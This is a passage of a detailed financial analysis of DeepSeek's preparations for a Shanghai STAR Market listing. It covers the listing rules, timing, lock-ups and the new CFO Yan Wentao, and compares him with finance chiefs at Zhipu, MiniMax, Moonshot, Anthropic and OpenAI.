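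The conversion is largely an accounting exercise, so the CFO does much of the work. An auditor establishes the company's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), and the company issues shares against them. Under the 2023 rules of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), a company must have operated for three years before an IPO, and it can count its years as a limited company only if it converts at book value. DeepSeek registered in July 2023, so it passed three years in July 2026. If it marked up its assets for the conversion, the three years would start again.

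The CFO also recommends how many shares to create. DeepSeek's registered capital is just under 20 million yuan, less than the 30 million that the STAR Market requires after an offering, but it can easily convert some of the investors' money into share capital. Raising its share capital above 400 million yuan would let DeepSeek offer as little as 10 per cent of its shares to the public, instead of at least 25. At the second round's price, 10 per cent would raise about 67 billion yuan ($9.9 billion) and 25 per cent about 202 billion.

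The number of shares also determines who can afford them. STAR Market investors must order at least 200 shares at a time. If DeepSeek divided itself into 1 billion shares, each would be worth about 605 yuan and the smallest order would cost 121,000 yuan ($17,800). With 10 billion shares, the smallest order would cost about 12,100 yuan.

### Tutoring and CITIC Securities

The next step is pre-listing tutoring. The company signs an agreement with a securities firm, which registers the tutoring with the CSRC's local office, in DeepSeek's case Zhejiang's. The firm teaches directors, senior managers and large shareholders their legal duties, and looks for faults in the accounts and internal controls. The local office then inspects the firm's work, and the managers take a test. Yan would be among those taught, and his department would correct any faults the firm found.

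The tutor normally becomes the *sponsor*, the firm that recommends the company to the exchange and answers for the quality of the application, and usually sells the shares too. Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities for its listing, but this may have overstated the arrangement. 金融界, citing 21财经, reported the same day that CITIC had begun due diligence (its own check of the company) but that the two sides had not signed a tutoring agreement. Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, heard that DeepSeek had been in touch with several leading brokerages about tutoring. CITIC told 腾讯科技 that it had no response for the time being.

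CITIC also invested in the second round. According to *STAR Market Daily*, its investment arm holds 7.65 per cent of the investors' partnership. That works out at about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Units of CICC, another leading brokerage, took smaller stakes. A sponsor that owns shares gains from a successful listing through both its fees and its shares, which gives it a reason to be lenient about problems in the accounts. Chinese rules deal with this mainly through internal conflict checks and disclosure.

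The timing of CITIC's investment is more awkward. The Securities Association of China's 2016 rules bar a brokerage's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the brokerage has signed an agreement to work on its listing or has started the work. CITIC's reported due diligence came about two months before its investment appeared in the register. CITIC may have committed the money earlier, the association may have relaxed the rule, or another brokerage may become the sponsor. Nobody has reported which of these is right, but Yan would want to know before DeepSeek signs anything.

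### Which accounts, and which listing standard?

An applicant needs three years of audited accounts and a clean opinion from the auditor on the figures and the internal controls. The CFO, the legal representative and the head of the accounting department must all sign the accounts.

These accounts also determine how a loss-making company can qualify. The STAR Market has five sets of financial standards, and a company has to meet only one. A loss-making company can use any of them except the first.

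| Standard | Minimum expected market value, billion yuan | Main other requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | A profit |
| Second | 1.5 | Revenue of 200 million yuan in the last year, and research spending of at least 15 per cent of revenue over three years |
| Third | 2 | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year, and 100 million of operating cash flow over three years |
| Fourth | 3 | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year |
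| Fifth | 4 | No minimum revenue, but advanced technology, a large market and proven early results |

Most discussion of a DeepSeek listing concerns the fifth standard, which was first used by drug developers without a product on sale. The CSRC decided in June 2025 to open it to AI companies. On 17 June 2026, two days after news that DeepSeek had closed its first funding round, the Shanghai Stock Exchange published a guideline on how AI model developers can qualify. In *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026), the exchange argues that these companies "urgently need the supporting role of the capital market" because they must keep spending on research, computing power and specialists. DeepSeek is worth about 150 times the required market value of 4 billion yuan, or $591 million by the conversion in Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing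 against US*.

The full text, from 上海证券交易所 (the exchange's Chinese name), sets conditions that are harder to put a number on. The company must:

- have at least one model that is already public and in large-scale use
- show a clear technical lead, with evidence such as its rankings in leading evaluations over the past year
- hold the government approvals that its services need
- have a definite plan for making money
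- comply with rules on data security, intellectual property and, if it does business abroad, the export of technology.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange says in an explanatory note that it will treat investment by experienced professional institutions as an important factor in judging a company's standing. DeepSeek now has many such investors.

A commentator in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* thought the guideline could have been written for DeepSeek. That is fair of the technology, but the commercial plan fits less easily, because Liang told investors in September that increasing revenue was not a priority. An examiner could reasonably ask how that fits with a rule against companies whose commercial prospects are plainly weak. Yan would have to write an answer that satisfied the exchange and that Liang would sign.

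DeepSeek may also have to obtain telecoms licences. In the register update of 24 November, it added two classes of telecoms service to its permitted business, one covering facilities such as data centres and bandwidth and the other covering information services and data processing. A company needs a licence for each class it provides, and adding a class to the register doesn't grant that licence.

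DeepSeek may not need the fifth standard. Its revenue for 2025 was about 48 million yuan, according to the leaked accounts, so an application based on that year would fail every other standard. But in the same accounts, revenue for January to July 2026 was 475 million yuan. Once auditors had approved the full-year accounts, DeepSeek would pass the fourth standard on revenue alone, and almost certainly the second.

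In July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial reports by the end of December and planned to file at the end of the year or in early 2027, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Accounts finished by then could hardly cover all of 2026. An investment banker told the *21st Century Business Herald* in September that DeepSeek might instead wait for a full year of accounts, so that investors would value it on audited revenue rather than a run rate. Its revenue was growing so fast that three more months of preparation could improve the figures a lot.

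### Application, review and sale

The company applies to the exchange, not to the regulator, the CSRC. Under a draft of the exchange's review rules, the exchange decides whether the applicant meets the conditions for issuing and listing shares and has disclosed enough. If so, it sends the file to the CSRC for registration; otherwise, it ends the review.

The exchange publishes the prospectus when it accepts the application, then sends written questions, and the company and its advisers publish their answers. Many of the questions go to the CFO's department, which would have to justify how it accounts for chip costs and customers' prepayments. A committee then votes on the application. The exchange and the CSRC have three months in total, and the company has up to three more to answer questions, so the official limit is about six months, not counting suspensions.

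After registration, which is valid for a year, the company and its underwriters meet fund managers to ask what they would pay, then set a price. The CFO and the founder usually present the company at these meetings. On the STAR Market, the sponsor's group must buy some of the shares at the offer price and hold them for two years, which discourages it from setting the price too high.

The last document before trading begins is the listing announcement. Under rules from 上海证券交易所 (2025), the company and all its directors and senior managers guarantee that the announcement is accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for it. Chinese company law counts the head of finance as a senior manager, so this would include Yan. If a prospectus contains major falsehoods, China's Securities Law allows fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan on each person directly responsible, and investors can also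 sue. This gives a CFO a strong personal reason to raise any doubts about the accounts before signing.

### Liang's votes and the recent investors

The STAR Market allows companies to give founders' shares extra votes. The cloud-computing company UCloud did so in 2020, giving each founder's share five votes. The exchange allows at most ten votes a share and limits these shares to directors who have contributed significantly to the company. Every share has one vote on some decisions, including changes to the company's articles and the choice of auditor. A company must create shares with extra votes before it lists.

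DeepSeek has no reported plan to do this and doesn't need to, because Liang already controls nearly all the votes. A founder with a large majority can keep it after a listing, and partnerships commonly hold shares in Chinese listed companies. The article in 钛媒体 argues that the investor partnerships will cause trouble, because the regulator will want to know how the partners' interests correspond to ordinary shares and whether backers such as Tencent will be able to sell. Those are sensible questions, but they don't mean that Liang will have to give up some control, as the article concludes. Public shareholders would get the right to information and independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board, but they wouldn't get a veto.

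The rules on recent investors have more effect. Anyone who becomes a shareholder in the 12 months before an application must hold the shares for 36 months from the date of acquiring them. 腾讯科技 and others reported that DeepSeek was considering a three-year lock-up for the second round, presumably because of this rule. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that the first-round investors appeared in the register on 14 July 2026. The second-round partnership appeared on 17 November. If DeepSeek applies before mid-July 2027, the rule covers both groups, and they could sell no earlier than July and November 2029 respectively. It would also cover the shares that the state AI fund bought in the first round, although the fund reportedly did not agree to any lock-up.

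Liang's control could make investors wait longer to sell. A controlling shareholder may not sell shares, including those held indirectly, for 36 months after the listing. If the exchange treats the investor partnerships' shares as Liang's because he controls their votes, Tencent and the others would have to wait until three years after trading begins, which could mean mid-2030 or later. Yan and the lawyers would need to settle this early because it affects what the investors thought they were buying.

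The same rule could reduce the benefit to employees. According to 金融界, people familiar with the plan said Liang hoped to use money from the IPO to offer key researchers better incentives. But if employees hold their shares through Ningbo Cheng'en, which Liang also controls, they may have to wait three years to sell them as well. If the company is still making a loss when it lists, senior managers and core technical staff also can't sell their existing shares until it makes a profit or three full financial years have passed.

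### Does a new finance chief count as instability?

The CSRC requires a company listing on the STAR Market to have had no "major adverse change" in its directors and senior managers in the previous two years. Reviewers look at what share of these people changed and whether the changes hurt the business.

Yan's appointment should not be an obstacle to listing. He replaced nobody, and filling an empty finance post before listing improves how a company is run. DeepSeek may have so few senior managers that adding one is a large percentage change, but it would be hard to call that change adverse. The exchange would probably ask who was responsible for the accounts in 2024 and 2025, before Yan arrived, and whether he has checked their work.

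If Yan left during the review, DeepSeek would have to explain why, find someone else to answer for the accounts and perhaps delay the listing. Liang has the votes to remove him, but doing so between the application and the first day of trading would be disruptive. This gives Yan some bargaining power that the ownership figures don't reflect.

The departures of several well-known researchers since late 2025 are a bigger problem, because the STAR Market applies the same two-year test to core technical staff. A company chooses whom to name in that group and can leave out people who have already gone. But the exchange can ask about anyone who led work on an important model, and DeepSeek would need to show that its research doesn't depend on them.

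### How soon could DeepSeek list?

The reports on timing fit together better than they first appear to, because they describe different events.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Plan or progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Bloomberg | Application at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and a listing in 2027 |
| 9 September | Reuters | CITIC Securities hired, and the IPO process to start in 2026 |
| 9 September | 21财经 | Due diligence under way, no tutoring agreement |
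| 24 September | 金融界 | No tutoring record on the CSRC's public platform |
| 22 October | *The Wall Street Journal* | Preparations speeding up for a possible listing early in 2027 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) summarizes the July report and adds that the timetable could change. Reuters' phrase about starting the process could refer to registering for pre-listing tutoring. 腾讯科技, relaying the same news, wrote that DeepSeek hoped to submit its application within the year, a much more demanding target.

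DeepSeek has almost certainly missed that target. Tutoring lasts at least three months, so the *21st Century Business Herald* calculated on 10 September that DeepSeek had to register for it that month to apply in 2026. Two weeks later, 金融界 found no record of a registration and called the schedule tight. No outlet had reported one by early December. Journalists might have missed an entry on the CSRC's platform, but they were watching closely. DeepSeek was also still a limited company in late November, and companies usually convert to joint-stock companies before they register.

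The second funding round probably caused much of the delay. A company that converts halfway through a round has to keep adjusting its share register, and DeepSeek did not finish updating its own until the second half of November. Now that the investors are in place, it can convert, sign with a brokerage and begin tutoring fairly quickly.

If DeepSeek registers for tutoring on 15 December, tutoring could end on 15 March 2027 at the earliest. The local office then has to inspect the work, so 1 April is an optimistic date for the exchange to accept the application. After that, the speed depends on how much the authorities want the listing. The chipmaker SMIC took just 45 days from acceptance to trading in 2020. Moore Threads, a loss-making designer of AI chips, took 158 days in 2025, which was also unusually quick. DeepSeek would begin trading in mid-May 2027 at SMIC's pace, or in early September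 at Moore Threads' pace.

Even at SMIC's speed, DeepSeek would miss the first quarter. The CSRC requires three months of tutoring only "in principle", and the government might well make an exception for DeepSeek. But the company's audited accounts for 2026 are unlikely to be ready before March either way. If DeepSeek applied in the spring, it could use those accounts, with little delay compared with the fastest realistic schedule.

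### What Zhipu and MiniMax show

Zhipu's case shows that it is hard to predict a listing date from a company's tutoring record. Zhipu registered for tutoring in Beijing in April 2025, then chose Hong Kong instead and listed there on 8 January 2026. MiniMax listed there the next day. In mid-September, seventeen months after Zhipu first registered, both were still preparing to list on the STAR Market, according to 投资界. Zhipu's switch to Hong Kong explains part of the delay. DeepSeek has a simpler route than MiniMax, whose Cayman Islands parent must meet additional conditions for foreign-registered issuers.

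A listing can also help a company that needs chips raise money quickly, as Zhipu's did. On 9 July, the day after its early shareholders became free to sell, Zhipu announced a sale of up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13 per cent below the previous close. It had received about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by 13 July, and the new shares made up only 4.25 per cent of the enlarged company. DeepSeek's second funding round took four months and diluted its existing owners by about 17 per cent, though it raised almost four times as much.

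Zhipu's listing shows the risk of setting DeepSeek's offer price too low. Zhipu first sold shares to the public at HK$116.20 each, less than a thirteenth of the price it received six months later, and its shares peaked at HK$2,980. If it had waited to sell most of its shares, it would have raised far more for the same dilution. Gains like these may explain why one market insider told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, three to five times its valuation in September. The insider gave no calculation, and Zhipu's shares have since fallen far below their peak.

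### What the prospectus would reveal

A prospectus would replace most of the leaked figures with audited ones. When Zhipu published its own for Hong Kong, outsiders learned that it had lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. DeepSeek's would give its revenue, its losses and the expense of employees' options for three years, along with several things that nobody outside has been able to establish:

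- **Dealings with High-Flyer.** The prospectus has to list transactions with the founder's other businesses and explain their prices. It would show who paid for DeepSeek's early chips, and how Liang put in his 20 billion yuan.
- **The people behind the partnerships.** The regulator requires a company to trace its shareholders back to their ultimate owners. One fund run by the investment firm Monolith, with 7.5 billion yuan in the round, has money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue, according to *STAR Market Daily*. The prospectus should also identify the other owners of Ningbo Cheng'en.
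- **Use of the models.** The June guideline asks for the number of users, the recent volume of requests and the company's rank in downloads. These figures, unlike OpenRouter's, would include traffic through DeepSeek's own services.
- **Senior staff.** Chinese prospectuses give the careers and the last year's pay of each senior manager and core technical employee. Yan's entry should settle the date on which he took the job.

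If DeepSeek's prospectus leaves anything out, it will most likely be details about its chips. A prospectus normally names the company's five largest suppliers and describes its main equipment, which DeepSeek would rather keep private. A company can ask permission to withhold state secrets or commercially sensitive details, and DeepSeek would have good reason to ask because American export controls on Nvidia's best chips are still in force.

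## Who does this job at other AI companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the job to someone who had already been a CFO. According to DoNews, among DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, Zhipu lost its CFO before it listed, while MiniMax and Moonshot divided the work between people with other titles. Yan's appointment differs from all of these because Yan is an investor who was given the full title without having held a finance post before.

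| Company | Who answers for the accounts | Who raises the money | Stock market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Peng Jianbiao until May 2025, then no clearly named CFO | Not reported | Listed in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, the founder | Xue Zizhao, formerly of Hillhouse | Listed in January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Song Sijia, head of finance | Zhang Yutong, president | Unlisted in September 2026 |
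| Anthropic | Krishna Rao, CFO | Rao | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, CFO | Friar | Unlisted, filed confidentially in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yan Wentao, CFO | Liang, and presumably now Yan | Preparing to list |

### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu had the most conventional finance chief of the six. Peng Jianbiao had advised on mergers as a partner at KPMG in Hong Kong and had been CFO of a company that supplies AI training data. He joined Zhipu in May 2023 and left two years later; nobody has reported why. Chang and Li report in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* that Zhipu signed its tutoring agreement on 31 March 2025, so he left within about two months of the formal start of IPO preparations.

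Zhipu still began trading in Hong Kong about eight months after he left, and DoNews found no clearly identified CFO in its public filings. His departure could complicate Zhipu's planned STAR Market listing, because the test for changes among senior managers covers the previous two years, which will include his departure until May 2027.

Somebody at Zhipu still had to make the accounting decisions. When the company installs a model on a customer's own servers, it counts the revenue once the customer accepts the work, but it spreads revenue from a cloud subscription over the length of the contract. If a customer accepts a large installation on 1 January instead of 31 December, the revenue therefore moves into the next year. Auditors examine contracts like these closely, whether or not anyone has the title of CFO.

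At MiniMax, founder Yan Junjie kept responsibility for finance while also serving as chief executive and chief technology officer, according to DoNews, which cites the company's prospectus. (His surname is a different Chinese character from Yan Wentao's.) The arrangement saves a senior salary and probably avoids some disagreements, but it makes the same person responsible for both the spending decisions and how the accounts present them.

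Xue Zizhao, the former Hillhouse investor, became MiniMax's vice-president for investment and financing and its joint company secretary. A company secretary handles board procedure and compliance with the exchange's rules, so Xue's job went beyond raising money. Xue is the closest precedent for Yan Wentao, since both left Hillhouse for an AI developer that was heading for a listing. But Xue had known MiniMax since its early days, worked there for more than two years before it went public, and never became CFO.

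Moonshot became a joint-stock company on 29 July 2026, which DeepSeek had not yet done as of late November. Moonshot's registration lists Song Sijia as head of finance. Zhang Yutong, a former managing partner at the venture firm GSR Ventures, has long handled Moonshot's fundraising. Zhang joined in April 2024 and became president in December 2025.

DoNews counts Moonshot among the companies without a CFO, which seems too strict. Chinese company law makes the head of finance a senior manager with personal duties, and "CFO" is mostly a business title for the same post. Song answers for Moonshot's accounts, though possibly with less influence than Zhang.

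DeepSeek's finance chief might first appear in an official record when the company converts. If its registration then takes the same form as this entry, it will name a head of finance, who could be Yan or the experienced deputy whom no report has yet identified.

### Krishna Rao at Anthropic

Krishna Rao was Anthropic's first CFO, as Yan is DeepSeek's, but he had already done the job twice. When Anthropic announced his appointment in May 2024, he was CFO of the retailer Fanatics Commerce, and before that of Cedar, a healthcare payments company. At Airbnb he led financial planning and later business development, and helped raise more than $10 billion, including through its IPO. Fortune (2026) describes financial planning as an increasingly common route to becoming CFO. Early in his career, Rao was an investor at the private equity firm Blackstone.

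His best-documented work at Anthropic was changing how it bought computing power. According to a profile in The Information, Anthropic had a cloud agreement with Google when he arrived, and he pushed for deals with several chip and cloud companies. Byron Deeter, a partner at one of Anthropic's investors, credits him with seeing that the company could grow faster with more partners. Deeter had an interest in praising the CFO before a listing, though having several suppliers is plainly useful when chips are scarce.

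These deals became very large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's listing document, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Some of the financing is complicated. The document's exhibits include $42 billion of debt, in the form of notes, arranged with the chip designer Broadcom to pay Anthropic's chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the interest compounds instead of requiring cash payments. If the whole sum stayed outstanding for five years, with interest added annually, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

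Anthropic's accounts also needed explaining to investors, because they showed a loss of about $80 billion even though the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, the amount Anthropic owed the noteholders rose too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

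Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October and priced its IPO on 18 November. *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO raises the stakes for its enterprise AI business* (Estrada, 2026) reports a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, above the original range of $70 to $78. The $81.3 billion total was a record, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). About $79.4 billion of it, before fees, went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

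Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. At that price, the shares Anthropic itself sold would have raised about $13 billion more. But one day's trading is a poor test of whether Rao and the banks priced them too low.

Rao has a large personal interest in the share price. *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story published by KSL, puts Rao's 2025 pay at $720,250 and reports that he received options on 1.4 million shares when he joined. That many shares were worth $116 million at the offer price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options and without adjusting for any share split since 2024.

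Like Yan, he works for founders who firmly control the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. However, a separate trust generally elects most of the directors, so a CFO who disagreed with the chief executive could appeal to a board that the founders did not choose. The founders can overrule the trust if enough employees join them, as Mowshowitz points out, but the trust is still a stronger check than any reported at DeepSeek.

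### Sarah Friar at OpenAI

Sarah Friar joined OpenAI in 2024. She had been an analyst at Goldman Sachs, then CFO of the payments company Square for six years, then chief executive of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Nextdoor went public while she ran it, as Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* notes. On paper, she was better prepared for an IPO than anyone else in the comparison.

In the spring of 2026, Friar reportedly advised against holding an OpenAI IPO that year. The Information first reported her doubts in April. According to a summary of that report in Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, chief executive Sam Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, but Friar thought the organization wasn't ready and questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support a $600 billion plan for servers. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that she had privately suggested waiting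 until 2027 because OpenAI could not yet meet the reporting standards of a public company, according to *OpenAI’s CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027*.

Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but they agree on her main objection. They also suggest that an experienced CFO can be right about whether a company is ready to go public and still have limited influence. Friar had reportedly been left out of important discussions about infrastructure and capital. Zitron, citing The Information in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, adds that she stopped reporting to Altman in August 2025. He also relays that OpenAI's margins fell in 2025 partly because poor planning forced it to buy expensive computing power at the last minute.

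Altman and Friar jointly denied any friction. In an analyst note, PitchBook (2026) considers the denial more revealing than OpenAI's missed revenue target. The denial is weak evidence, since executives would deny a false story as readily as a true one. PitchBook argues more convincingly that OpenAI had $1.15 trillion of fixed infrastructure obligations but variable revenue, and that investors would need several more quarters of results to judge whether it could pay.

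OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June anyway. At a staff meeting on 19 August, Friar said OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). By then, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and OpenAI's losses had widened (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Friar told staff that the IPO was "a milestone, another fundraise", and that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility.

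In September Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not list in 2026. This matched Friar's advice, but Altman gave the state of AI safety as the reason, so it isn't clear that she persuaded him. 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), a short item from 4 December, says OpenAI has no listing plan for now. Given the June filing and what Friar told staff in August, this probably means OpenAI has not set a date. OpenAI had recently cut the valuation it was seeking in its latest funding round to $1.25 trillion.

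### How much does earlier experience explain?

Investing is a common background for these jobs. Rao worked at Blackstone, and Friar was a share analyst. Unlike Yan, both then ran finance departments at ordinary companies and went through a stock market listing before moving to AI companies.

Yan will also have less time to learn before an IPO. Rao had thirty months at Anthropic, and Xue had more than two years at MiniMax. If DeepSeek lists between May and the autumn of 2027, Yan will have had eight to twelve months.

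An article on 凤凰网 places his appointment in a wider trend of investors taking jobs at companies. The trend is real, but the earlier hires resemble only part of his job. Xue and Zhang joined AI developers and raised money for them, but neither is known to have taken charge of the accounts. The same is true of Dai Lidan at Xiaohongshu and Jiang Kai at ByteDance.

Six companies are too few to show whether experience matters. Zhipu and MiniMax listed without a named CFO, Anthropic listed with an experienced one, and OpenAI has an equally experienced one but has not listed. This doesn't show that a company can do without a CFO, because investors were eager for AI shares, the exchanges have different rules, and Anthropic's offering was far larger than Zhipu's or MiniMax's. A finance department's weaknesses usually become apparent later, when the company has to correct its accounts or misses a forecast,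 and the three listed companies have been public for less than a year.

There is also less evidence about the Chinese companies than about the American ones. Most of it comes from one essay based on filings, and that essay identifies the senior people but not the accountants beneath them. Zhipu may have had an excellent finance director who never appeared in the press.

### Is the CFO chiefly a translator?

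DoNews argues that an AI company's CFO most needs the ability to explain technology in terms investors understand and to translate computing power into a valuation. It applies this to Yan, Rao and Friar, and attributes the view of Yan to unnamed foreign media. It also says CFOs are missing at AI companies in China because traditional finance chiefs can't make sense of companies that lose money and have no stable revenue.

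This is partly right. In early December, Friar said investors ask most about trust and making money from the product, and answering such questions is a kind of translation. But Rao had to explain an $80 billion loss at a company that was generating cash, which took knowledge of accounting rules more than skill at describing models.

The Chinese cases fit the theory less well than DoNews supposes. At MiniMax and Moonshot, the people who dealt with investors were not responsible for the accounts. Both companies evidently needed a translator, but they didn't make that person CFO. Zhipu's traditional CFO stayed for two years, and there is no evidence that he left because he failed to understand the business.

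The American CFOs spent much of their effort on a different problem, deciding how much computing power to buy, from whom and with whose money. 赵's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？* reports that Friar said in a September interview that her team was working on the company's needs for 2030 to 2035. New capacity can take three years or more to arrive, but OpenAI has to pay for it now. If the forecast is wrong, a company has to either turn customers away or pay for machines it can't use.

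Friar's advice to delay is the hardest case for the theory to explain. She reportedly told Altman that the company wasn't ready, whereas a translator would have helped him make his case to the market. DoNews finds it surprising that a CFO would hold back a listing, since taking the company public is part of the job, but it is much less surprising if the job includes judging whether the accounts are good enough to publish.

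DeepSeek may have less need than most AI companies for a CFO who can explain its plans to investors. Liang did that himself in May and had no trouble raising the money. He has more use for someone who can work out how many chips DeepSeek can afford to order at once, and who will tell him if that is fewer than he wants.
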